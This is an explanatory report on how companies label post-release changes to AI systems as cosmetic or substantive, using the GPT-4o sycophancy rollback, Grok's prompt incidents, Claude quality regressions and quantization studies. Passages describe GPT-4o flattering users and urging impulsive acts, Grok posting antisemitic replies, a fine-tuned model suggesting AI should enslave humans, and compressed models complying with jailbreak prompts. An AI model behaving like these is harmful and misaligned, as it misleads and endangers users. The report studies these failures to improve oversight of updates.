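# Classifying changes to deployed AI systems as cosmetic or substantive

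## What can change in a deployed AI system, and what the label decides

A deployed AI system is one that people can use, through a chat window or from inside another company's software. Companies keep changing these systems after release by retraining the model, rewriting its instructions, replacing the filters around it or moving it to cheaper hardware. Before release, a company normally gathers evidence that the system is safe enough to offer, but each later change could mean that the evidence no longer describes what users get. Repeating every test after every change would nearly halt updates, so companies ship changes that look cosmetic after a light check and send only those that look substantive back through a full safety review.

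Companies must classify a change before anyone has seen its effects in use, and labelling it substantive creates far more work than labelling it cosmetic. If their judgement gradually shifts towards the label that takes less work, a growing share of substantive changes will ship as cosmetic, although nobody decided to lower the standard. "Classification drift" is a descriptive name for this process, not an established technical term, and no AI company appears to have published a measurement of its rate.

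### The parts of a deployed system

A system such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called weights that training has adjusted to produce useful text. Users never interact with the model alone. The operator adds a system prompt before each user's message, with standing instructions on tone, permitted subjects and available tools. Safety filters, often smaller models known as classifiers, check inputs and outputs. A retrieval component looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Tools let the model take actions such as searching the web or issuing a refund. A router may choose among several models and send easy questions to a cheaper one. Users reach the system through a chat application or an API, a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests.

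*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far untested method of evaluating AI, uses the term "configured system" for the model together with the rest of the deployment, including permissions, memory, workflow, data and operating context. A model that behaves acceptably in isolation can exceed its authority once it has tools and reads text from untrusted sources, so tests of the model alone are weak evidence of how the configured system will behave.

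In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes after deployment into three layers. The model layer covers anything that alters the weights, including further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization (storing the weights at lower numerical precision). Rounding each weight from sixteen bits to eight, for example, is a routine change that halves the memory the model needs. It slightly alters almost every weight without any retraining.

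The system layer includes the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, tool access, routing, and the amount of computation the model may use for an answer. A common change at this layer is deleting a paragraph from the system prompt, which takes minutes and doesn't change the weights.

Abraham and Bucknall's surface layer includes differences between the chatbot and the API, and the substitution of one model for another during a session. A company might move its chat application to a new model version and leave the API on the old one for another month. Such differences can also be permanent. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default around OpenAI's models in a way that OpenAI's own API does not, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same weights.

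Abraham and Bucknall argue that current governance rules apply mainly to the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer. In any case, a change's layer is a poor guide to how much the change alters.

### From proposal to release

Suppose an engineer at a company with a customer-service assistant wants to cut the system prompt by a third to make each reply cheaper and faster. She tests the new prompt on a few hundred stored conversations, sees no difference that worries her, and submits the change for release. The submission form has a field for labeling the change as cosmetic or substantive.

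If a change is labelled "cosmetic", a colleague reads the edit, automated regression tests check that what used to work still works, and the new prompt goes live the same afternoon. A change labelled "substantive" waits for full review. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI systems that act physically, recommends a similar split, made after an analysis of the change's likely impact. Minor changes may need only targeted regression tests, while changes to the machine's body, physical authority, exposure to hazards or core behaviour may require the system to be evaluated again.

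OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, describes how the company reviews a model before release. The review begins with offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced model designers also spend significant time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Safety evaluations can block a launch. In May 2025 these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track general progress than to block releases. The last step is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new model and the company studies their ratings, preferences and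 patterns of use.

OpenAI applies two heavier steps only to some candidates. If a model may be a frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what AI can do, OpenAI checks whether releasing it might enable severe harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. If a model is a frontier model or introduces a risky new product surface, OpenAI staff and outsiders also red-team it, attacking it to find weaknesses. Someone therefore has to classify each candidate before it is clear which tests it must pass.

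According to the same post, OpenAI's engineers often test many minor adjustments to the training process independently, then combine them into one updated model, which the company evaluates for launch. A label could apply to each adjustment or to the combined update, and those labels might differ.

OpenAI gave no figures there for the duration, staffing or cost of the process, so any estimate has to start from the kind of work involved. Automated tests need computing time and someone to read the results. Conversations with experts take up the time of people who are in short supply, and an A/B test cannot end until enough users have used the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, draws a sharper contrast between automated tests and slower work. Every model that the policy covers goes through "scalable evaluations",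 which are automated and have score levels fixed in advance. "Deep dives" supply further evidence where reviewers want it, and can include red teaming by human experts, assessments by independent evaluators and laboratory studies in biology. An automated suite might finish overnight, but a laboratory study will take longer.

Buyers of AI services also face retesting costs, though on a smaller scale. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight people who build or use machine-learning APIs. One engineer at a small company said that ideally the firm would rerun its own benchmark after every model update, but that this "implies a large cost". Eight interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they show that even a private benchmark, which is far less than a safety review, can be too expensive to rerun after every update.

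Under OpenAI's framework, when it is unclear whether the policy covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders from several functions, makes the final decision. The group also reads the test results and recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still applying the framework in August 2026, when a few days of evaluations, together with expert assessments, left it unable to rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. But someone has to notice that a case is doubtful before the group can decide it. For the shortened system prompt, that person is most likely the engineer who wrote it or the colleague who reads it, and if neither sees a problem, no senior group will hear of the change.

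### Two labels and two errors

The labels are most useful when they refer to earlier safety evidence. A change is cosmetic if people judge that it does not affect the behaviour, capabilities or risks that the evidence covered. It is substantive if it does affect them, in which case the evidence may no longer hold. The first definition deliberately depends on judgement and the second on actual effects, so a change judged cosmetic can turn out to be substantive.

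Neither definition depends on the size of a change or the effort it takes. Translating every menu in a chat application may take a team a month and still be cosmetic. Deleting one sentence from a system prompt is substantive if that sentence kept the assistant from recommending doses of medicine and the earlier tests depended on it.

Other work on AI safety takes a similar approach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It treats every model update, data refresh or new tool as a change that may invalidate earlier evidence, and it proposes claims that compare the new configuration with the prior one. OpenAI's framework covers, among other things, significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they make an existing report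 on its capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". But if OpenAI has found that a model does not cross its "High" capability threshold, versions that it distils, fine-tunes (trains further on a smaller set of data) or quantizes from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

Srivastava goes further and replaces the two labels with four outcomes. Each piece of evidence carries a list of the components on which it depends and a note of how critical each one is. A change then has an effect on that piece of evidence according to the size of the change and the strength of the dependency:

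| Dependency of the evidence on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means no new decision may rely on the evidence until someone has rerun the test. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim. Srivastava's invented example is an agent that issues refunds. A major change of model invalidates the evidence that the system blocks refunds above the limit and requires a person to review a monitoring drill. It does not affect a record of how quickly staff detect problems, because that record does not depend on the model.

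The table shows that one change can invalidate one piece of evidence while leaving most of the rest valid, a difference that a single label can't show. A company with only two labels has to choose between them based on the worst-affected piece. The scheme still requires judgement, because someone must declare the dependencies and decide whether a change is a patch or a major one. That person can be wrong in the same way as the engineer with her form.

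The natural baseline for judging a change is the last version of the system that went through full review. If a team edits a prompt twenty times and compares each version only with the one before, every edit can look trivial even though the final prompt has little in common with the one reviewers tested. Srivastava leaves the accumulation of small patches out of the model but advises organizations to set a limit on cumulative change.

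The company must also keep a snapshot of the baseline, meaning a fixed and identifiable version that it can test again. A product name is not enough, because the model behind it can change. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese company DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" in service while changing the model behind it across ten documented releases in nineteen months.

From here on, misclassification means labelling a substantive change as cosmetic. The company then relies on evidence about a system it no longer runs. Users are affected first, because any problems the full review would have caught reach them, and the company may notice late or never. Average scores can hide these problems. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared Google's image-recognition service in November 2020 and February 2022 and found that it had improved overall, but its accuracy in detecting stop signs had fallen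 by more than 60 percentage points. A reviewer who looked only at the overall score would have had no reason to ask for more tests. How Google classified the changes it made between those dates is not public.

Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. A misclassified change is different, because a company can fully review a change without announcing it, or announce one in its release notes after barely testing it. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard rates providers' disclosures using public documents and ordinary API access, so it cannot show which label a company chose internally.

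The opposite error, over-classification, sends a change through full review even though the earlier evidence would still apply. This wastes work and delays other changes that need the same reviewers. It can also cause direct harm. For example, attackers might find a phrase that makes an assistant reveal other customers' data, when a small filter update would stop them. If forty attacks succeed each day and full review takes ten days, the delay exposes four hundred people, even though the update did not carry the risk that the review guards against. No AI company appears to have published such a case, so its frequency is unknown, but companies do sometimes need to make changes quickly. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to correct the flattering version of GPT-4o, and then took about 24 hours to return to the previous model.

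A company also cannot avoid both errors by making no more changes. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, reject a general halt to updates because conditions of use change, and a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to them. They focus on what users need to know about updates and do not estimate the harm from delay, but their argument counts against sending every change to full review.

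### Changes in the world around the system

Safety evidence can also go out of date when nobody has changed the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which assesses Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to pursue hidden aims of its own, warns that a safety case "degrades silently as the system and its environment evolve". Its list of events that should prompt a reassessment includes model updates, which somebody proposes and can label, and new intelligence about threats, which comes from outside. The same weights can also turn out to be more dangerous a year later, because better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities keep appearing. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats any single measurement of a frontier model's capability as a lower bound.

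Events of this second sort call for monitoring and periodic review. Nobody has proposed a change to classify, so they are outside the scope of this report. If the company responds by retraining the model or adding a filter, that is a deliberate change and needs a label like any other. Systems that keep learning from data in the field are harder to categorise, because their behaviour can change without a new proposal each time. The company's deliberate act is deciding to let the system learn, and if it labels that decision cosmetic, it in effect gives the same label to everything the system later learns.

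## Small edits that changed behaviour a great deal

AI companies have published a few detailed accounts of updates that changed a system far more than they expected. The most detailed describes the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the almost one year the model had been in ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted the April update to make the default personality feel more intuitive, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each candidate had looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it alone.

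One candidate changed how OpenAI trained the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

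OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The company gave no figures for the weight of each signal, but an invented example shows how changes that look harmless can add up. Suppose a flattering answer scores two points below a frank one on the primary signal and three points above it on user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores one point lower overall. Suppose three separate changes then each shift ten percentage points of weight from the primary signal to ratings. Any one of them alone would still leave the flattering answer half a point behind, but all three together put it half a point ahead, so training starts to reward flattery.

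The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related subjects, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and it decided to launch, which it later called the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered overruling the testers the biggest mistake. His view is relevant to how much weight a second opinion should carry.

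OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, completed it on Friday, and watched early use over the weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. By Sunday it was clear that the model was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. An emergency edit to the system prompt that night removed much of the effect, and OpenAI had fully restored the earlier version about five days after the release began.

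The update went through OpenAI's normal release process, including safety checks, so this was not a case of a team labelling a change cosmetic to avoid review. But the company expected "a fairly subtle update" and so did not announce it in advance. That prediction was wrong, and the review was unlikely to catch the error because it included no test for sycophancy. Running more of the same tests might not have helped.

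OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and so promised to try to tell users about even subtle changes. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations and let behavioural problems, such as those involving deception, reliability or personality, block a launch even when the only evidence was qualitative, but it did not promise to run every test on every change.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

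OpenAI's emergency edit showed that a few lines of instructions can offset much of the effect of training, but such edits can also do damage. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, runs a version of its Grok chatbot that replies to people who mention it on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, 2025, someone changed the bot's system prompt so that it would give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of "white genocide" and an anti-apartheid song.

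Grok's replies about "white genocide" stopped within a few hours, but xAI took more than a day to explain them. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company blamed an edit that violated its internal policies. xAI already had a code review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that this process "was circumvented", in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It promised further checks and, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), made the prompt public. Because the edit bypassed review, the incident reveals little about how well reviewers classify changes, but it does show how much one prompt edit can alter a system whose model stays the same.

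The July incident is closer to ordinary engineering, since by xAI's account nobody meant to edit the prompt. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code that runs before the model receives its input, and the update unexpectedly added retired instructions to the bot's prompt. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off that afternoon, about 16 hours after the update.

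To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part does. Its full statement, reposted on the site *groks instructies*, lists eleven revived instructions. Several are style rules, such as avoiding obvious remarks, leaving out links and answering in the language of the post. xAI held three of the eleven responsible. One encouraged Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people. Another asked it to reflect the tone of the post, and the third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". A bot that matches the tone of a thread full of hate speech produces more hate speech. Someone reading the last two instructions on a change form could reasonably have taken them for style advice.

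xAI also stated that no other service using its Grok models was affected. If so, the same weights behaved acceptably elsewhere, and the fault lay in what the bot received as input. Only xAI could check this, and outsiders have reason for some caution, because Musk had announced a significantly improved Grok a few days earlier and the company may have changed other things in the same period. The statement describes end-to-end tests and red-teaming that xAI carries out when it connects a new model version to the bot. It does not make clear whether the upstream code update, which contained no new model, went through any of them.

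A week later xAI again made small prompt edits, this time to address further problems in Grok 4 (Willison, 2025). One added line required answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

### Claude with the same weights

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has described two groups of changes that made Claude's answers worse without altering the models' weights. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run the models for millions of users. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, in spring 2026.

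| Change | Went live | Intended benefit | Fixed or reversed | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing fault for some requests to the Sonnet 4 model | August 5, 2025 | Not stated | September 4 | 30 |
| Optimisation of text generation on one type of chip | August 25, 2025 | Speed | September 2 | 8 |
| New code for choosing each next word | August 26, 2025 | Precision | September 4, for the first model affected | 9 |
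| Claude Code's default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4, 2026 | Shorter waits | April 7 | 34 |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26, 2026 | Faster, cheaper resumption | April 10 | 15 |
| Length limits added to Claude Code's system prompt | April 16, 2026 | Shorter answers | April 20 | 4 |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, and those requests got worse answers. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply on August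 29, but Anthropic did not at first connect them with the load balancing change because it looked like a standard one.

The new word-selection code failed because of a clean-up. To write text, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers had found that the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list on Google's TPU chips, and had installed a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the root cause, a mismatch in numerical precision between two parts of the calculation, and removed the workaround as no longer necessary. Most engineers would call deleting a patch that seems redundant a cosmetic change, but this patch had also been hiding a different fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely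 wrong results, though only for certain models and batch sizes, and without the workaround these errors reached users.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and only opened an investigation late in the month. Anthropic announced on September 12, in its public incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes a test. Privacy controls also made the faults harder to reproduce by restricting which conversations engineers could read.

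A change to Claude Code was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. Finding the cause took over a week because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce.

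The prompt edit added one instruction, which limited the text between Claude's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task required more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. After complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The drop is modest, and with enough evaluations one will fall by chance, but a similar drop in two models makes chance less likely. Anthropic removed the instruction immediately. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, which brings these edits closer to full review.

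Anthropic had anticipated the effects of the lower reasoning effort. Its internal tests had shown slightly less capable answers and much shorter waits, and it explained the change to users inside the product, but it misjudged whether they would prefer better answers or faster ones. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports any change in refusals or in other behaviour that safety evaluations measure. The cases therefore show that small edits can make answers worse while passing the usual checks, but not whether the earlier safety evidence still held.

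### Comparing versions under control

Several things change in a live service in the same week, and a company's explanation of an incident depends on its own investigation. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, was an early attempt to measure such changes from outside. It put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

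Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the test could not show that GPT-4 had become worse at maths, because every number in it was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it was not, so neither score was good evidence of mathematical ability. The June version had also started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure to run. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that behaviour had changed but capability might not have. This distinction matters less when classifying an update, because a change in behaviour alone can invalidate earlier evidence. For example, a customer's software that ran GPT-4's code automatically would have broken in June, even if the model was as capable as before.

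Chen, Zaharia and Zou could not know what OpenAI had edited, but Jan Betley and colleagues made their own edit by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks whose solutions contained security vulnerabilities. The work appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's accompanying summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. But it also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect "emergent misalignment" and found it in several other models, including Alibaba Cloud's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

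The 20% figure applies to questions that the researchers selected, and the rate in ordinary conversations could be much lower. Still, programming tests would have revealed none of this behaviour. The study's comparisons matter even more to anyone who reviews training data. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the conversation framed as educational. So nearly the same code could be harmless or harmful to the model's general behaviour depending on the request that came with it, and a reviewer who looked only at the code might not see the difference.

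Few companies would knowingly train a product on insecure code, but a large dataset can contain bad examples that nobody has noticed, in code or in other subjects. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) replicates the original experiment in full on Alibaba's Coder model. Its main comparisons use the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B models, and besides insecure code it uses 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice, matched with the same number of examples of good advice. Because the matched sets cover the same subject and provide the same amount of training, a researcher can attribute a difference between two models fine-tuned on them to the content of the advice.

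### Rounding the weights

Companies quantize a model to save memory, without intending to change its behaviour. At 4 bits, each weight can take one of only sixteen values, and the copy is about a quarter the size of the original. The chat models people run on their own phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies.

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models, of three to four billion weights each, with copies quantized to 8 and 4 bits. In one setting, the model received a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, to test whether it would continue that reply. In the other, it received jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals, with no part of the reply supplied.

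In the setting with a forced opening, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original model's exactly, and an automated judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of the prompts. But verdicts changed about equally often in each direction, and the overall rate of harmful replies did not change significantly in any of the models. A reviewer who compares individual replies before and after an update will therefore find many differences even when the update has had no net effect.

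At 4 bits, two of the three models did shift, in opposite directions. Given the compliant opening, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%. Kaya read a sample of the replies and estimated a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests whose wording resembled a jailbreak. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant shift in either setting.

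Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. When Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, or replaced them with random ones of equal size, individual copies moved by up to several points in either direction, but the average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift. Applying half of the real error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but hardly changed the model's fit to ordinary text. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which is one reason the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is cosmetic or substantive.

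Companies that quantize a model usually check whether it still does its job well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether that check can replace a safety test. The study covers six models of up to about seven billion weights, each at several levels of compression. It looks for copies whose quality score rose, or fell by no more than two percentage points, while their refusal rate on harmful requests fell by at least ten points. Nine copies met this description. In the worst, a one-billion-weight Llama model, the quality score rose by 8 points and the refusal rate fell by 68. Both judges that labelled the replies were language models, but all nine copies kept their classification when the second judge relabelled a sample of over 11,000 replies.

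*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models of seven to eight billion weights. When quantized to 8 bits, none lost more than 1.9% of its score on multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, a model that its developers had adapted to medicine lost almost a fifth of its score on one examination. Qwen2.5-7B lost at most 1.7% of its accuracy, yet its rate of refusing harmful medical requests fell by 17.8% relative to the original. Its score on emergency cases also fell by over a quarter, but that group had only 19 cases, and Twagirayezu and Mitra treat the result only as a reason to look further.

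These studies disagree in places. Kadadekar found that two compressed copies of the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 refused 21 to 23 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's standard 4-bit copy became more cautious. The two studies used different compression methods and different prompts. Their results agree on Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format, which left refusal unchanged in Kaya's two sensitive models and moved the judged refusal rate by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's tests. All of the models are small by current standards, and anyone can download them. The studies don't establish whether the largest commercial models react to rounding in the same way, and only the owners of those models can test this directly.

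### How often an edit has large effects

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic wrote about these incidents because something had gone wrong and users had noticed. The many unremarkable updates produced no postmortems, so the published incidents exaggerate the danger of a typical edit. The experiments suggest by how much. Nine of Kadadekar's 45 copies were dangerous, and all nine were either among the more heavily compressed or made with two particular 4-bit methods. None of the 16 most mildly compressed copies was dangerous. Twagirayezu and Mitra found that 8-bit copies lost almost no accuracy, and Kaya's study confirmed a shift in two of six comparisons at 4 bits.

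Sixteen results without a failure also don't rule out a substantial failure rate. Even if each copy were an independent trial, a true failure rate of about 17% would produce no failures about one time in twenty. Copies of the same six models are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) has the largest count of repeated changes. The researchers ran 36 recipes for fine-tuning a language model to detect false answers, 59 times each. A recipe fixes the base model, the data and the training settings. Between runs of a recipe they changed only the random seed, a number that determines which training examples the run draws, their order and some of the starting weights. Most runs produced a working model, but for one recipe about one run in five fell below the required accuracy, and several of those did little better than guessing.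 A recipe that never failed on one task could fail in most runs after the researchers adapted it to a related task.

Retraining on the same recipe is about the smallest edit a developer can make to a model, so a failure rate of one in five is striking. But in the case just described, the models were specialised detectors trained on a few thousand examples at most, and the rate varied from recipe to recipe, so nobody can apply it to a company's prompt edits or server updates. Developers also seldom publish their own figures. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found that only three reported more than one training run and none stated how often a run fails.

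No published study appears to report what share of all changes to a deployed commercial system altered its behaviour significantly. This share cannot be estimated from public incidents, because nobody outside the companies knows how many edits caused no incident, and because subtle changes in behaviour may go unreported. People notice when a chatbot praises Hitler or inserts Thai characters into an English sentence, but they might not complain about one that refuses slightly fewer dangerous requests than it did last month.

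A low rate of substantive changes would not make it safe to assume that a change is cosmetic. Suppose a company makes a thousand changes a year and ten of them are substantive. A reviewer who labelled every change cosmetic without reading it would be right 99% of the time, but all ten substantive changes would reach users after only a light check.

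## Why no test sorts changes reliably before release

To judge whether a change is cosmetic, a reviewer can look at how much the developer altered, which component changed, what the developer intended, what the new version is called, how much measured behaviour changed, and whether the earlier safety evidence still applies. All six are useful, but none is both quick and reliable.

### The size of a change and its place in the system

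The main advantage of judging a change by its size is that two people who count the same thing get the same answer. A program can count the lines of code that differ, the share of weights that changed or the computing power used in retraining, and European guidance uses computing power as an indicative threshold for some modifications. A larger change also has more chances to disturb something. The compression studies roughly support this, since 8-bit copies usually stayed closer to the original model than 4-bit copies did.

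Kaya's shuffled rounding errors are the clearest evidence against relying on size, because they matched the real errors in size but not in effect.

The usual measures of a change's size miss some changes entirely. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a hypothetical retailer that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. The retailer's staff use the vendor's settings page to change the weight of each criterion and lower the score needed for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but who gets interviews changes, and the system's risks may change too. Counting altered settings would not help much either, because one setting can affect every applicant while another affects almost none.

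The component being changed is a more promising guide, because engineers know roughly which parts of the system depend on which. A company could send every change to the weights, system prompt or safety filters to full review and release changes to menus and colours without it. A program can apply this rule if each component has its own files. Schnurr recommends that regulators publish a list of where risky changes usually occur, covering the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and the arrangements for human oversight.

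Schnurr also gives an example in which this approach fails. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors in its care of surgical patients:

- System A estimates, before an operation, a patient's risk of death within 30 days or of a major complication.
- System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give, and is more cautious with patients whom System A rates as high-risk.
- System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for high-risk patients and allows low-risk patients more variation, so that staff face fewer false alarms.
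- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly on the basis of System C's output.

The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it would probably not count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act. But the other vendors validated Systems B and C with the old scores. Suppose System A used to give a 78-year-old woman a risk of 9% and now gives her a more accurate 5%, and System C treats anyone below 6% as low-risk. Although nobody has changed System C, it will now alert a nurse only after a larger drop in her blood pressure. If that alert comes late, System D may meanwhile suggest moving her out of intensive care.

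The hospital example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. In a real case of the same kind, Anthropic's load-balancing change in August 2025 altered no model but still gave many users worse answers. A company could extend its list to everything that depends on a changed component, but it would need an accurate map of those dependencies, and in the hospital example the vendor of System A may not know that System C exists.

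### What the developer meant and what the company called it

The developer usually knows more about a change than anyone else. If she intends to alter how an assistant answers medical questions, she already has good reason to call the change substantive. Having no such intention is a much weaker reason to call a change cosmetic, because safety reviews exist largely to find unintended effects. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users to be subtle, and a developer who trains a model on programming exercises would have no obvious reason to expect its answers on philosophy to change.

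Ordinary maintenance can have unintended effects too. In another version of Schnurr's example, the retailer regularly retrains its system on the latest twelve months of applications. The type of data and the purpose stay the same, but performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. If few older people applied last year, for instance, the model is trained on less data about older applicants.

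Several people may also change the same system for different reasons. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients by priority. Its vendor keeps retraining it, while the hospital's data engineers modify it through an API without the vendor's direct oversight. Each group could honestly state the purpose of its own changes without knowing how the system would behave with both groups' changes combined.

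Outsiders can at least check a model's version name. Many software developers change the first number in a version name when an update is incompatible with earlier versions, and the last number when it only makes repairs. AI companies could already do something similar, since Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine model providers they examined offered versioned or dated names through their APIs. If providers chose names by strict and public criteria, users could tell how important an update was from its name.

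DeepSeek's May 2025 update of its R1 model shows how far current practice is from that. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) named the new version R1-0528, after its release date. *DeepSeek quietly updates R1 AI model amid anticipation for next-gen tech* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the company said it had "completed a minor update to the R1 model", and that the new version first appeared on Hugging Face without documentation or an announcement. A later company post, quoted in PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Upgrades AI Reasoning Model to Rival OpenAI and Google*, described a "minor version upgrade".

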